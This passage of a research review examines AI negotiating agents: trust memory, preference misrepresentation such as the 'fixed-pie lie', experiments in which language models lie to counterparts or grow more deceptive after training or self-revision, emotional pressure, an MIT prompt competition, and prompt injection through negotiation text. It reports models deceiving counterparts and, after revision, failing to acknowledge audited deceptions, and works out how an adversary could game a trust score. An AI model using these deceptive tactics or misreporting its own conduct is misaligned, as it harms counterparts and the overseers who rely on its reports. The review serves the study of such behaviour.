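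Distrust also did harm, because the agents accepted fewer proposals from parties they distrusted, even when the deal was above their limit. Under the fixed behavioural measures, Gemini directed most of its distrust at honest hard bargainers, which it mistook for the saboteur. But high trust never led an agent to accept a deal below its limit.

### Gaming the memory

The saboteur in this study behaved in much the same way throughout and didn't try to manage its reputation, and Sarker and colleagues name adaptive adversaries as a subject for future work. Their updating rule shows what such an adversary could do. For two of the three methods, the new trust score is:

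new trust = 0.7 × old trust + 0.3 × rating for the latest game

If a party alternates between cooperating fully, for a rating of 1, and wrecking the game, for a rating of 0, its trust score settles into a cycle between 0.41 and 0.59. It then enters each game it wrecks with a score of 0.59, above the 0.55 that Sarker and colleagues count as high trust. The party can continue this indefinitely, because each cooperative game restores the trust lost in the previous one.

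A real rating would be less extreme. The agents in the study carried over only the scores, and an agent that could read past transcripts might notice the pattern. When the agents chose their own criteria, they gave 73% to 77% of the weight to consistency and willingness to compromise, and at most 3.3% to obstruction. A patient adversary can be consistent and willing to compromise, particularly on issues it doesn't care about.

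### Whether memory protects a language model

A language model without memory can still be steered. Its counterpart may remember every session, and a trick that works once can work indefinitely because the model has no record of earlier sessions. GPT-4.1 repeatedly sold below its limit to o3 and had no way to become more careful. A counterpart can also learn a popular model's habits by practising against it, before meeting the particular agent that uses it.

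Memory helps against repeated tricks if the agent uses it to decide how much to believe and whom to deal with. It becomes a weakness when past failures lead the agent to accept worse terms, since the counterpart can cause those failures. A program can easily keep these two uses separate, but this is harder with a language model that reads a summary of past dealings and then decides everything at once. A note that a supplier "never goes below $50" might be a useful warning, or it might lead the model to offer $50.

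The steering argument also applies to language models, because it depends only on how an agent responds to behavior its counterpart controls. The finding that learning between sessions raises an agent's average score has not been tested in one-to-one bargaining between language models. The trust study comes closest, but it measured whether a group reached agreement, not who got the better terms. A direct test would put the same model through a series of price negotiations, with and without its records of earlier sessions, against one counterpart that bargains normally and another trained to exploit what the model remembers.

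## Deception: hiding and misrepresenting preferences

The seller that refused three deals in a row to get a better price never said anything false, but it led the buyer to believe that it could not accept the low price. A counterpart can deceive through its offers, its refusals or its words, and a precaution that works against one of these may be useless against another.

### Four kinds of deception

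The table applies four kinds of deception to the buyer and seller from the earlier example, on the assumption that the buyer checks every offer against its reservation value of 0.30.

| Kind | What the seller does | Possible result for the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Won't say whether price or delivery matters more to it | Settles for the even split, worth 0.50, and misses a trade worth 0.70 |
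| Bluffing about alternatives | Invents a customer who will pay the middle price | Accepts 0.35 when it could have had 0.70 |
| Misrepresenting priorities | Claims to care most about price | Offers the seller the wrong trade |
| False statement of fact | Promises fast delivery but can only deliver slowly | Signs a deal that looks worth 0.65 and gets 0.35 |

Concealment is the mildest tactic, and under a strict definition it isn't deception, because it withholds information without creating a false belief. Bluffs and misrepresented priorities do create false beliefs, but only about the seller, so checking the deal's value still keeps the buyer from accepting a loss. That check doesn't catch a false statement about the goods, because the buyer calculates the value from the seller's description.

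### Cases near the lines

Suppose the buyer uses a frequency model, which counts how often the seller repeats each value, and the seller cares more about delivery than price. The seller's first four offers all have the high price, with slow, normal, fast and normal delivery in turn. Its fifth offer has the middle price and normal delivery. Price stays the same in three of the four steps between offers and delivery in only one, so the model gives price a weight of 0.75, although its true weight is 0.40.

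Each of these offers is worth at least 0.40 to the seller, which would honour any of them. But the seller chose them to create a false belief, so it is misrepresenting its priorities even though it says nothing false in words. Proving this requires access to the seller's utility function or code, because a seller that really cared about price might make the same offers.

Negotiators that use words can also mislead without saying anything false. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that could have accepted $1.29 called $1.95 a "fair price", which is an opinion. A Claude Opus 4.7 seller falsely claimed a lowest price about $1 above its real one. The paper grades honesty from 0, for an outright lie, to 4, for helping the other side at one's own expense. A misleading but technically true statement scores 1, withholding information scores 2, and being open while still pursuing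 one's own interest scores 3. Two language models that knew both sides' true limits did the grading. They ranked the experiments almost identically but drew the line between lying (0) and misleading (1) in different places.

*The Misrepresentation Game* (Gratch, Nazari and Johnson, 2016) explains that the American Bar Association forbids lawyers to knowingly misrepresent facts, but does not count statements about price or value in a negotiation as facts, because people expect some "puffing". Critics reply that such lies harm the other side and are unethical even where they are legal. Lying about one's lowest price would probably pass as puffing, but inventing a customer is harder to defend because whether a customer exists is a matter of fact.

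### How a false preference pays

ANAC's call for the 2026 league illustrates the gain with two people dividing a basket of fruit. Anna likes cherries best, then apples, then bananas. Bart likes bananas best and cherries least. If both are honest, Anna takes the cherries, Bart takes the bananas and they share the apples.

But if Anna knows what Bart likes, she can pretend that bananas are her favourite too, then offer to give them up in return for the apples and the cherries. Suppose that each person's favourite fruit is worth 3 points, the next 2 and the last 1, and that Anna claims Bart's whole ranking as her own.

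| | Anna's real value | Anna's value as Bart sees it | Bart's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Anna claims Bart's ranking | 5 | 3 | 3 |

Anna and Bart have 8 points to share because their preferences differ, but Bart thinks there are only 6 and that each of them gets 3. Honest bargainers would split the extra 2 points, but Anna keeps both. Bart has no reason to complain because the split looks equal to him.

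### The misrepresentation game

Gratch and colleagues turned this trick into a formal problem. The liar has to learn what the other side wants while revealing little, and then state false preferences that make the deal it wants look fair and efficient. Let aᵢ be the liar's true weight on issue i, āᵢ the weight it claims and bᵢ the other side's weight. Let xᵢ and yᵢ be the amounts of issue i that the liar and the other side receive. The liar chooses its claims to maximise

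a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ

for a division that looks efficient and meets the condition

ā₁x₁ + … + āₙxₙ ≤ b₁y₁ + … + bₙyₙ

The condition means that, judged by its stated preferences, the liar must not appear to get more than the other side.

If every issue is the same size and each side's weights are a ranking, the best lie is to claim exactly the same preferences as the other side. Gratch and colleagues call this the fixed-pie lie. It works because, when both sides seem to want the same things, every division looks equally efficient. The liar can choose whichever even-looking division gives it most of what it really wants.

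In a negotiation over five issues that can be divided freely, one side gives them weights of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the other gives them the reverse. If both are honest, each takes its two favourite issues and half of the middle one, for 10.5 points. If one side lies and claims to have the other's weights, it can take its three favourite issues and three-eighths of the fourth. That share appears to be worth 7.5 points but is really worth 12.75, and the honest side gets 7.5.

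In all 14,400 combinations of rankings that Gratch and colleagues checked, a negotiator who already knew the other side's preferences did at least as well with this lie as with honesty. The lie gained nothing if the two sides really wanted the same things.

A liar that has to discover the other side's preferences takes more of a risk. People who answer a question usually expect an answer in return, so each question the liar asks obliges it to make a claim about its own preferences. If it falsely says that it loves apples and then learns that the other side dislikes them, it has to take the apples or admit the lie. In a simulation with one to ten questions, the fixed-pie lie earned the most once the liar had learned all of the other side's preferences, but an honest agent sometimes did better when the liar had learned only some of them.

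### Fooling people

People may be easy targets for this lie because many already assume that the other side wants the opposite of what they want. To test the lie, Gratch and colleagues asked 75 people online to imagine themselves in a written negotiation over fruit. Everyone received the same final offer, and only the opponent's statements about its own preferences varied. Participants rated the offer's fairness and their trust in the opponent on five-point scales.

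| Opponent's statements | Accepted the offer | Fairness of the offer | Trust in the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-pie lie | 88% | 3.73 | 3.15 |
| Honest | 58% | 2.81 | 3.04 |
| None | 56% | 3.04 | 3.19 |

The lie made a lopsided offer much more acceptable, but this doesn't show that liars do better than honest negotiators. The honest opponent revealed what it wanted and then demanded an unfair share, while a real honest negotiator could have made a fairer offer, which might have been accepted. The negotiation was also imaginary, with about 25 people in each group and nothing at stake.

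Gratch and colleagues suggest that the victim test the liar by proposing the reverse of the liar's deal. Bart could offer to take the apples and cherries and leave Anna the bananas. If Anna's claims were true, both deals would be worth 3 points to her and she wouldn't mind the swap. In reality it would cut her from 5 points to 1, so she has to accept a bad deal or contradict herself. The test is safe for Bart because he gets 3 points either way.

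### A league for misleading opponents

In the 2026 Automated Negotiation League, agents earned points for deceiving each other. At the end of a session, each agent's estimate of its opponent's utility function was compared with the truth by Kendall's rank correlation, which checks, for every pair of outcomes, whether the estimate puts them in the right order. The correlation is 1 if every pair is in the right order and −1 if every pair is reversed. The rules convert it to an accuracy between 0 and 1 and add a share of one point to the advantage that the agent gained from the deal:

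accuracy = (1 + rank correlation) ÷ 2

score = advantage + own accuracy ÷ (own accuracy + opponent's accuracy)

If the two agents' correlations are 0.6 and −0.2, their accuracies are 0.8 and 0.4. The first agent gets 0.8 ÷ 1.2, or two-thirds of the point, and the second gets one-third. An agent that produces no estimate gets nothing.

An agent can raise its share by modelling its opponent better or by hiding its own preferences better. Raising the first agent's correlation from 0.6 to 1 brings its share to 0.71, while lowering its opponent's correlation by the same amount, from −0.2 to −0.6, brings it to 0.80. The agent already ahead therefore gains more from hiding, while the one behind gains more from modelling.

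Under the formula, the first agent also gains more from misdirection than from secrecy. If its opponent guesses the ranking at random, the correlation is about 0 and the first agent's share is only 0.62. To earn more, the first agent has to make its opponent get the ranking backwards. But an opponent that expects this can reverse its estimate, turning a correlation of −0.6 into 0.6, so the misdirection has to be unpredictable.

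Misdirection can also worsen the deal. The buyer's estimate has a rank correlation of 0.89 with the seller's true preferences after the ordinary offers in the earlier account of frequency models, but 0.38 after the five misleading offers described above. If the seller's own accuracy is 0.8, this raises the seller's share of the point from 0.46 to 0.54. However, a buyer that wants a deal worth about 0.7 now proposes the middle price with fast delivery, worth 0.20 to the seller, instead of the low price with slow delivery, worth 0.60. If the two end up splitting both issues evenly as a result, the seller's advantage falls from 0.43 to 0.29, a loss of 0.14 that exceeds the 0.08 gain from misdirection.

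ANAC announced the winners in Bremen on 20 August 2026. Its public leaderboard shows the results of one of the tournaments that ran during the season, with 25,600 negotiations in eight scenarios, and is not the official result. ChangAgent led with 5,154 points, followed by AgentNexus_2.0 with 5,092 and Snake with 5,020. Snake is not among the 32 teams listed for the official competition.

The leaderboard gives each agent only a total score, so readers can't tell whether the best deceivers also got the best deals. An agent could rank high mainly through good bargaining or mainly through hiding its preferences. The rules require every team to submit its code for later use, so researchers could rerun the agents and report the two parts of the score separately.

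### Language models that mislead

AI negotiators were deceiving each other before today's language models existed. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Mike Lewis and colleagues (2017) trained small neural networks on conversations in which people divided books, hats and balls, then had the networks bargain and rewarded good results. Without being programmed to, some of the agents showed interest in items that were worth nothing to them and later gave those items up as if making a concession. The finding rests on examples, however, and *Used Car Salesbots?* notes that studies from that period did not measure honesty.

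Later experiments counted how often models lied. In *LLM Rationalis?*, some models, most often OpenAI's o4-mini, falsely claimed to have alternatives to the deal. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had 13 models negotiate job offers, licences and prices in scenarios adapted from business-school courses. Lie rates were about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but in single digits or the low teens for xAI's models. Since the models had similar reasons to lie, the spread suggests that developers' choices have a large effect on how often a model lies.

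Negotiators that lie often do not necessarily gain from it. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, when only one side knew the other's limit, the informed side scored between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty, meaning its messages were typically misleading. Yet it got the smaller share of the gains with all five models. Uninformed buyers took 58% to 70%, and uninformed sellers took 62% to 68%.

As explained earlier, the informed agents asked for less and conceded more, and their misleading messages didn't make up for this. With GPT-5.2, removing all messages cut the uninformed buyer's advantage by about half, so informed sellers did better when neither side could send messages. Removing messages made little difference to uninformed sellers. The experiment doesn't show the effect of deception alone, because the researchers did not run the same informed agents with instructions to be truthful.

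The paper also plots each model's honesty against its earnings. Claude Opus 4.7 was the least honest of the five, and all of them earned about half of the gains. This comparison can't show whether honesty helps a model earn more, because every model played against itself, and the two sides' average share is always half when they reach a deal.

### Training for profit

Training can make deception more effective. The same researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rewarding it only for its own share of the gains. They used two training methods and trained the model as a buyer, a seller or both at once. Nothing in the reward favoured lying, and the training penalised the model for drifting far from its original behaviour.

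Trained buyers moved the price in their favour by 45% of the available gains, and trained sellers by 35% or 47%, depending on the method. Honesty fell by 0.35 points for buyers and by up to 0.72 for sellers. In tests on more expensive goods, prices again moved in the trained party's favour and honesty fell again.

Without messages, the trained buyer's effect on the price almost disappeared, which suggests that it had learned to influence the price through its messages. The trained seller still got higher prices without messages but closed very few deals, so it relied mainly on aggressive offers.

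With one of the two methods, the trained seller's average price was above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on average. The buyer was the untrained Qwen3-8B, so the seller's profit depended partly on a mistake that checking each price against the limit would have prevented.

### Bidders that revise their own instructions

A language model can also become more deceptive without any training. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) simulated 50 competitions in which two service providers bid for a client's contract. Each bidder had a private description of its abilities and costs, and the client saw only what the bidders said. After a session, a bidder reviewed it and rewrote its own instructions. GPT-4o played both the client and an auditor that was given the facts and counted false claims.

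The table shows the results for bidders whose instructions didn't mention deception and which revised them without guidance.

| Model | Bids won before revision | Bids won after | Turns with deceptive content before | Turns with deceptive content after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 8% | 44% | 52% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% | 32% | 44% | 56% |
| GPT-5 | 6% | 48% | 64% | 78% |
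| Grok 4 | 10% | 40% | 36% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 36% | 54% | 70% |

All six models won more often and deceived more often. Ying and colleagues also found that much of the deception was deliberate, and that Gemini explicitly chose to deceive 80% of the time in its reflections.

Whether the extra deception won the bids is less clear. When the researchers told unrevised bidders that they could deceive, all six models deceived in more of their turns, but none won more than 12% of bids. Revision probably improved the bids in other ways too.

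Ying and colleagues conclude that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that once everyone uses it, nobody can do better by switching to something else. Their experiment can't establish this because each bidder revised its instructions only once, and nobody tested whether honest bidders could succeed among deceptive ones over many rounds.

The comparison with honest bidders also has a problem. Some agents were guided to revise their instructions towards truthful strategies, and they often won. Gemini won every bid. But under this guidance Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 distinct false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents that revised freely. The paper interprets the higher number as the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires, although it defines the measure as a count of deceptive claims. These agents made false claims in fewer turns but made more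 of them in total, so their results are weak evidence of how a truthful bidder would do.

The lies also differ from those in most bargaining experiments. A bidder that exaggerates its abilities makes the contract look more valuable to the client than it is, so a reservation value can't stop this kind of deception.

### Noticing a counterpart's lies

*Used Car Salesbots?* rated agents on credulity as well as honesty. On its credulity scale, 2 means that an agent evaluates claims critically and 3 that it tends to trust them without objecting. When only one side knew the other's limit, the uninformed side scored between 2.25 and 2.69, which was somewhat too trusting given how misleading the claims were. When neither side knew, agents scored between 1.44 and 2.05, which suggests slight scepticism, although the second of the two judges found sellers more trusting. Training the small model for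 profit made it a better deceiver, but also a slightly more credulous buyer when neither side knew the other's limit.

These scores measure whether an agent went along with claims, but an agent might doubt a claim without objecting. The price results suggest that trust did little damage, because the uninformed agents kept making ambitious offers whatever they appeared to believe. Sarker and colleagues found the opposite problem in their agents, which identified a saboteur quickly but often failed to use that knowledge when they voted.

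Letting bidders challenge each other's claims did little to reduce deception either. In a version of the bidding game with several rounds that allowed such challenges, 80% to 92% of sessions contained at least one falsehood when the instructions didn't mention deception, compared with 84% to 94% when each bidder made a single proposal. The pairings differed, so the comparison is rough.

Offers may be better evidence than tone. Gratch and colleagues point out that a mismatch between what negotiators say and what they offer can be a good sign of deception. A program can look for these mismatches, for instance when a seller that claims to care only about price keeps conceding on price and never on delivery. The swap test also needs no skill at reading people. None of these experiments tried it on a language model.

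### What deception costs the deceiver

Deceivers can lose deals. When *Used Car Salesbots?* trained one model for profit in both roles and let it play against itself, the model closed fewer deals than before training, and the two sides' combined gains fell by up to 14% of the total available. A seller that insists on a false minimum price also risks losing a deal that would have profited both sides, if the most the buyer would pay is below that price.

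Negotiators who lie may also lose future business. According to Gratch and colleagues, people who catch a negotiator inventing better offers often feel abused and may refuse to deal again. The fixed-pie lie is safer for the liar because the victim thinks the deal was fair. But a company that tells different lies to different customers can be found out if the customers talk to each other. This risk is greater if the company negotiates through a language model, because every conversation leaves a transcript that customers can compare.

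None of this matters much when the parties meet once and can't identify each other. That was the case in both *Used Car Salesbots?* and the bidding game, so a lie had no consequences after the session. These experiments can therefore show what models do under those conditions, but not whether deception would be profitable in a market where buyers remember it.

### What carries over to resisting deception

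With language models, as in the misrepresentation game, a negotiator can profit from faking its preferences whenever preferences are private and the other side cares about fairness or tries to infer what its opponent wants. Language models often do both. The size of the danger is different, though, because untrained models deceive often but are bad at profiting from it, while training for profit can make them better at getting money out of the other side.

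To resist deception, a model should not lower its demands because of a claim it can't check, such as the counterpart saying that it has a rival offer or that its price is final. Conceding to such claims gives the counterpart a reason to make them. The model can still use the counterpart's stated priorities to choose among offers it values equally. But a buyer should verify claims about the goods or write them into the contract, for example with a lower price if delivery is late.

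The techniques from ANL 2026 are untested against language models. Misleading offers may work less well in short conversations, which give an opponent model few offers to count. A language model may also be influenced more by a plain statement about priorities than by a pattern of bids, in which case lying in words would be easier and more effective than making misleading offers.

### What carries over to an honest negotiator

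A model trained to be honest can use only some of the competition's lessons. It can keep its reservation value private, decline to answer questions and open with an ambitious offer, because none of this requires a false claim. On the scale in *Used Car Salesbots?*, such a negotiator would score 2 or 3. The finding that concealment protects a negotiator therefore still applies, but a language model also needs a truthful way to refuse when a counterpart asks for its limit, since it can be asked questions and a program in ANAC's main league can't.

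Decoy offers don't carry over to such a model because, although each offer is genuine, they are meant to mislead the other side.

Full secrecy also has a drawback. The seller in the example gains if the buyer learns that the seller cares more about delivery, because the buyer will then propose the trade that suits them both. An honest seller can reveal its priorities, preferably in exchange for the buyer's, and still hide how little it would accept. We can't learn from ANL 2026 how well this works, because an agent that made its preferences clear lost part of the extra point even when the deal improved.

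No one has tested how much honesty worsens a language model's results in two-party bargaining. A test would compare the same model negotiating with and without permission to mislead, while keeping its offers equally firm. In the existing experiments, training for profit reduced honesty, and some bidders made more false claims after receiving guidance towards truthfulness than before. Asking a model afterwards whether it deceived isn't a reliable check either. After bidders had revised their instructions to deceive better, Gemini's and Qwen's answers failed to acknowledge about 30% of the cases in which the auditor had found deception.

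## Persuasion and attack through language

Besides lying, a counterpart can charm, plead, threaten, or send text that a language model mistakes for an order. Agents in ANAC's main league receive only offers, so these tactics don't affect them, and the rules disqualify entrants that exploit bugs. The main league has therefore produced no evidence about the effect of words. Some evidence comes from ANAC's smaller leagues with human participants, and more comes from experiments in which language models talk to each other.

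### Anger, rapport and lies in the 2017 league

ANAC opened its human-agent league in 2017. *Results of the First Annual Human-Agent League* (Mell, Gratch and colleagues, 2018) describes its platform, IAGO, which let the two sides exchange offers, messages, statements about their preferences and emotional displays. People picked their messages from a fixed list, while agents could write anything. Each agent negotiated with about 25 people recruited online. Each pair had ten minutes to divide 14 items of four kinds.

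The organisers gave separate prizes for points and for likeability. To measure likeability, they asked people how satisfied they were with the deal, how much they liked the opponent and whether they would negotiate with it again, all on seven-point scales. Five teams entered, and the organisers added a baseline agent that made fair offers and displayed only positive emotions.

LyingAgent earned the most points, 9.64 more than the baseline on average. It was friendly and used the fixed-pie lie, pretending to want the same items as the person. Agent Cena, which made aggressive remarks and displayed anger, came second at 6.86 points above the baseline. The difference between the two could be due to chance. People liked the baseline best. Agent Wotan, which won the likeability prize, scored 1.18 below it.

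The league's results can't show how much Cena's anger helped it, because Cena also opened by demanding 90% of the total value and conceded slowly, a strategy that does well in the main league without any words. People who received more messages from Cena liked it less, while those who received more from Wotan liked it more. Mell and colleagues attribute Wotan's popularity to rapport, but they also describe its text and emotions as neutral. Wotan conceded further and faster than Cena, so people may simply have liked the better terms.

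Both Cena and Wotan became less popular as they took a larger share of the points. LyingAgent was the only agent that did not, although its deals were closer to a 70/30 split than to an even one. People seem to have judged an agent by how fair the deal looked, and the lie made an unfair deal look fair. The lie worked only when LyingAgent had good information. When it made many offers, it did much better against people who had told it more about their preferences.

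### Trading favours in 2018

If people punish an opponent they dislike, an unpopular agent should lose points in later negotiations. The 2018 league tested this by having each person negotiate with the same agent three times and awarding prizes only for total points.

*The Likeability-Success Tradeoff* (Mell, Gratch and colleagues, 2019) reports that an agent called Equalist won with 89.72 points, compared with an average of 76.96. Equalist offered the person a very good deal in the first negotiation in exchange for getting one in the second, then bargained hard in the third. Glinda, an agent that concentrated on being friendly, was the best liked.

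Equalist seems to have lost almost no points by doing its favour. It earned 24.5 points in the first negotiation, while the average agent earned 24.8. It earned 36.1 in the second, compared with an average of 26.7, and its total implies that it earned about 29 in the third, compared with an average of 25.9. Mell and colleagues suggest that people understood they owed a favour but lost track of how big it was.

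Across all the agents, likeability fell as the agent's lead over the person grew, and rose with their combined points. When the combined total was low, though, agents with a big lead were no less liked. Perhaps people who miss the good trades also fail to notice that they are losing, or perhaps people resent losing only when there was something worth sharing. The data can't show which explanation is right, or whether losing made people dislike an agent or disliked agents bargained differently.

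### Agents that set the rules in 2019

The two best agents of 2019 did well by taking control of the procedure. Aydoğan and colleagues report that Dona changed the interface to tell people to answer questions with the emoji buttons, and that Draft made people describe their preferences in a set order. They concluded that people tend to accept protocol changes made by a machine, and the organisers decided to fix the interface rules in advance for the next edition.

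These instructions were open and fairly harmless, but people obeyed even though neither agent had any authority over them. Obeying the other side is therefore a weakness that people share with language models.

### Free text in 2025 and 2026

ANAC later replaced the fixed list of messages with free text. Its *HAN 2025 Pilot* (2025) invited attendees of that year's International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence to bargain against agents for prizes totaling up to $1,000. The first full edition followed in 2026. Under the rules in *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition at IJCAI 2026* (2026), the two sides took turns as in the main league, but an agent could attach text explaining or arguing for an offer, and the person could write anything in reply. The scenarios included procurement and resource division. Entrants could start from a sample agent that, according to the *HAN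 2026 Template Documentation* (2026), uses an add-on called NegMAS-LLM.

ANAC lists 19 teams in the official competition. Its public leaderboard is not the official result and covers only one tournament from the season, with 576 negotiations in two scenarios. Closerv22 led with 5,948 points, while the default agent had 2,500. That gap doesn't isolate the effect of language, because entrants could improve their agents' bidding as well as their text. The leaderboard also doesn't show whether the agents that got the best deals were the ones people preferred.

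Free text also exposes agents to attack, because a person bargaining with a language-model agent can type instructions as easily as arguments. ANAC gives one award for deals and one for people's ratings, and neither measures how well an agent resisted such instructions.

### Pleas and insults against early language models

In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) tested emotional pressure on language models. They built NegotiationArena, a platform on which two models exchange resources, divide $100 or haggle over a price. Each turn, a model sent a message and a formal offer while its reasoning stayed hidden from the other side. Models that pretended to be desperate improved their results by about 20% against the standard GPT-4. Aggression could work too. In one game, a model told to be cunning mocked an offer of $50 and got $60.

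The emotion may have mattered less than the refusal. In another game, GPT-4 proposed an even split and GPT-3.5 replied with a move that broke the rules. GPT-4 pointed out the mistake, then raised its offer to $60. GPT-3.5 had not pleaded or threatened, so GPT-4 might have conceded after almost any reply except acceptance. Early models in other experiments also made concessions without getting anything in return.

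All of these models are long out of date. In the more recent test with begging, insulting and unyielding sellers, GPT-5.4 still made a profit as a buyer when the seller begged.

### The MIT competition

The largest study of how language models influence each other is a competition that MIT researchers held in February 2025. Entrants wrote prompts for negotiating agents, and every agent ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini. The organisers wanted differences in the results to come from the prompts, so they told the model to act as if it had never learned anything about negotiation and to base all of its behaviour on the entrant's advice.

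Entrants practised on the sale of a used lamp. In a preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over the price of a used table, and entrants then received their results. The final had 197 agents and three scenarios, which were the sale of a used chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. Each agent negotiated with every other agent in both roles, making 197 × 196 = 38,612 negotiations per scenario and about 116,000 in total. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) gives a total of more than 180,000 because it includes the preliminary round.

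The organisers judged the agents on four measures:

- The value an agent claimed for itself. When only the price was at issue, this was the improvement over the agent's best alternative, and no deal counted as zero. For the contracts it was a number of points, with a maximum of 3,500 and 500 for no deal.
- The value created, which was the two sides' combined points in the contract negotiations.
- The counterpart's satisfaction. After each negotiation, the counterpart's model filled in a questionnaire, designed for people, about the outcome, the process, fairness and the relationship.
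- Efficiency, measured by the number of messages.

To study style, the researchers had GPT-4.5 rate every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and showing empathy for the other side, and dominance meant being assertive about one's own interests. A prompt for a friendly but firm negotiator could score high on both. One of the researchers separately rated a fifth of the prompts, and the two sets of ratings agreed well.

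After the preliminary round, entrants on average made their prompts less warm and more dominant. The results suggest that reducing warmth was a mistake.

### More deals, slightly worse terms

Warmer agents did better on average in all four scenarios, but only because they reached more deals. When they did reach a deal, they got slightly worse terms. The table shows the estimated change in an agent's own result for each extra 10 points of warmth, with dominance held constant.

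| Scenario | Average rate of deals | Effect across all negotiations | Effect when there was a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table (preliminary round) | 75% | +$1.20 | −$1.20 |
| Chair | 68% | +$0.60 | −$0.20 |
| Employment contract | 69% | +22 points | −7 points |
| Rental contract | 63% | +45 points | −18 points |

The $0.20 loss on the chair could be due to chance. The other effects are statistically significant.

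Whether warmth is worthwhile depends on how many deals would otherwise fail. Let p be the share of negotiations that end in a deal, D the average result of a deal and N the result of no deal. If warmth raises the share of deals by a but costs c in each one, it is worthwhile when:

a × (D − c − N) > p × c

In the rental negotiations, the deal rate was 63%. A negotiator scored 500 points without a deal and, judging from the averages, about 2,720 with one. Warmth lowered the score from each deal by 18 points, so it was worthwhile if it raised the deal rate by more than half a percentage point. The average gain of 45 points across all negotiations implies that warmth raised the rate by about two and a half percentage points. If every negotiation had ended in a deal anyway, warmth would have lowered the average score by 18 points.

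Dominance had less consistent effects. A ten-point increase in dominance was associated with $0.80 more in completed sales of the chair and about 6 more points in completed employment contracts, but with no clear gain on the table or the rental contract. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, reports that warmth helped agents reach deals and dominance helped them claim value, but the evidence that dominance helped comes mostly from the chair.

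MIT Sloan describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", whose prompt called for ruthless tactics and no concern for fairness. Its counterparts often walked away, so it struggled to claim value for itself. Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", had instructions to build rapport like a therapist and then use everything it learned to get as much as possible out of the deal. It did well at reaching deals, creating value, claiming value and satisfying its counterparts.

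### How much the warmth result proves

Warmth and dominance together explain at most about 1% of the variation in what an agent earned from one negotiation to the next. These small effects add up over hundreds of negotiations, but tone is a very weak predictor of how any single one will end.

The effects may also have other causes. Nobody assigned warmth to the agents at random, and people who wrote warm prompts may have written better prompts in other ways. The researchers also found that positive language, thanks and questions correlated with reaching deals, while long conversations correlated with failure. But negotiators thank each other once they have agreed and talk for longer when they can't agree, so these patterns may be results of success and failure rather than causes.

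Warmth raised the combined value in the contract negotiations, but the effect disappeared when the researchers counted only completed deals, so warmth did not help agents find better trades. Dominant agents created slightly less value in their completed deals.

The satisfaction scores need similar caution. Warm agents left their counterparts more satisfied overall, but among completed deals, 10 extra points of warmth raised satisfaction by no more than 0.004 on a scale where the typical score was about 5.7. GPT-4o-mini apparently gave almost every completed deal the same rating, so the scores mostly reflected whether the agents reached a deal. The researchers also found only a moderate correlation, 0.576, between the method's ratings and people's own ratings of 228 negotiation experiences. By contrast, people in the 2017 league gave quite different ratings to agents that differed in manner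 and terms.

### Nice words and soft offers

The result need not contradict the lesson that ANAC's organisers drew from their first six competitions, that uncooperative opponents exploit agents that are too nice. Agents that can't talk can be nice only by offering better terms. An agent that talks can be generous in its words while staying firm in its offers, as Therapist 2.0 was told to be.

The two findings also agree on deal terms, since ANAC's soft agents gave away value and so did the MIT competition's warm agents when they reached a deal. The overall results differ because more negotiations failed at MIT, where about a third of those in the final ended without agreement. When de Jonge's MiCRO strategy met past ANAC winners in three-party talks, even the agent with the most failures reached a deal nine times in ten. An agent has less to gain from being soft when most negotiations already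 end in agreement.

An ANAC program walks away or runs out of time because of the offers it receives. GPT-4o-mini could also walk away because of how the other side treated it, so good manners could help secure a deal, which they can't do in the main league.

Politeness may matter less when the other side has no good alternative to a deal. Jared Curhan, one of the competition's organisers, told Walsh that a side with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even if it is treated coldly. A buyer with only one possible supplier, for example, would probably put up with rudeness. By the same reasoning, a model instructed to close every deal gives its counterparts no reason to be polite.

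A direct test of tone would have a coded strategy set the offers and a language model write the messages, warm in half the negotiations and cold in the rest. Any difference in the results would then come from tone alone. The MIT competition couldn't separate the effect of tone from the effect of the offers because each prompt shaped both.

### Planning before the first offer

The overall winner, NegoMate, planned before it bargained. MIT Sloan reports that its prompt used chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The agent had to work out its role and goals, how much each issue mattered and when to walk away. Walsh adds that it considered possible concessions and the other side's priorities before making offers.

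The prompt that earned the most points in the contract negotiations, which may have been NegoMate's, called for the same kind of preparation. It instructed the agent to compare several strategies and hide the whole analysis from its counterpart. That agent ranked in the 99th percentile for value created, and its counterparts were the second most satisfied in the competition.

This success seems to conflict with Cosentino and colleagues' car negotiations, where making agents write a plan before each offer didn't improve their deals. But those agents ran on models that already reasoned before answering, and both sides had to plan. GPT-4o-mini doesn't reason at length unless prompted to, and most of NegoMate's counterparts had no comparable plan. Planning may have given NegoMate an advantage that a current reasoning model would have without being told to plan. The successful prompts also differed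 from their rivals in many ways, so we can't tell how much of their success was due to planning.

Any language model benefits from keeping its negotiating plan hidden, because it can reveal the worst deal it would accept by including its reasoning in a message. Competition programs don't have this problem, since their calculations never leave the program.

### Arguments and instructions

Persuasion gives a model a reason to accept an offer, or pressures it to do so, while prompt injection gives it an instruction. Persuasion can work even when the model correctly identifies the source of the text, as when a buyer agrees to a higher price because the seller pleads poverty. Injection depends on the model giving the seller's text an authority that the seller doesn't have.

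Some messages are hard to classify as persuasion or attack. A seller might write that it can't quote a price without the buyer's budget. If the buyer's model answers because it accepts this claim, which may be true, that is persuasion. If the model answers because it treats any demand for information as a command, the seller has effectively injected an instruction, perhaps unintentionally. An observer who sees only the messages can't always tell which happened.

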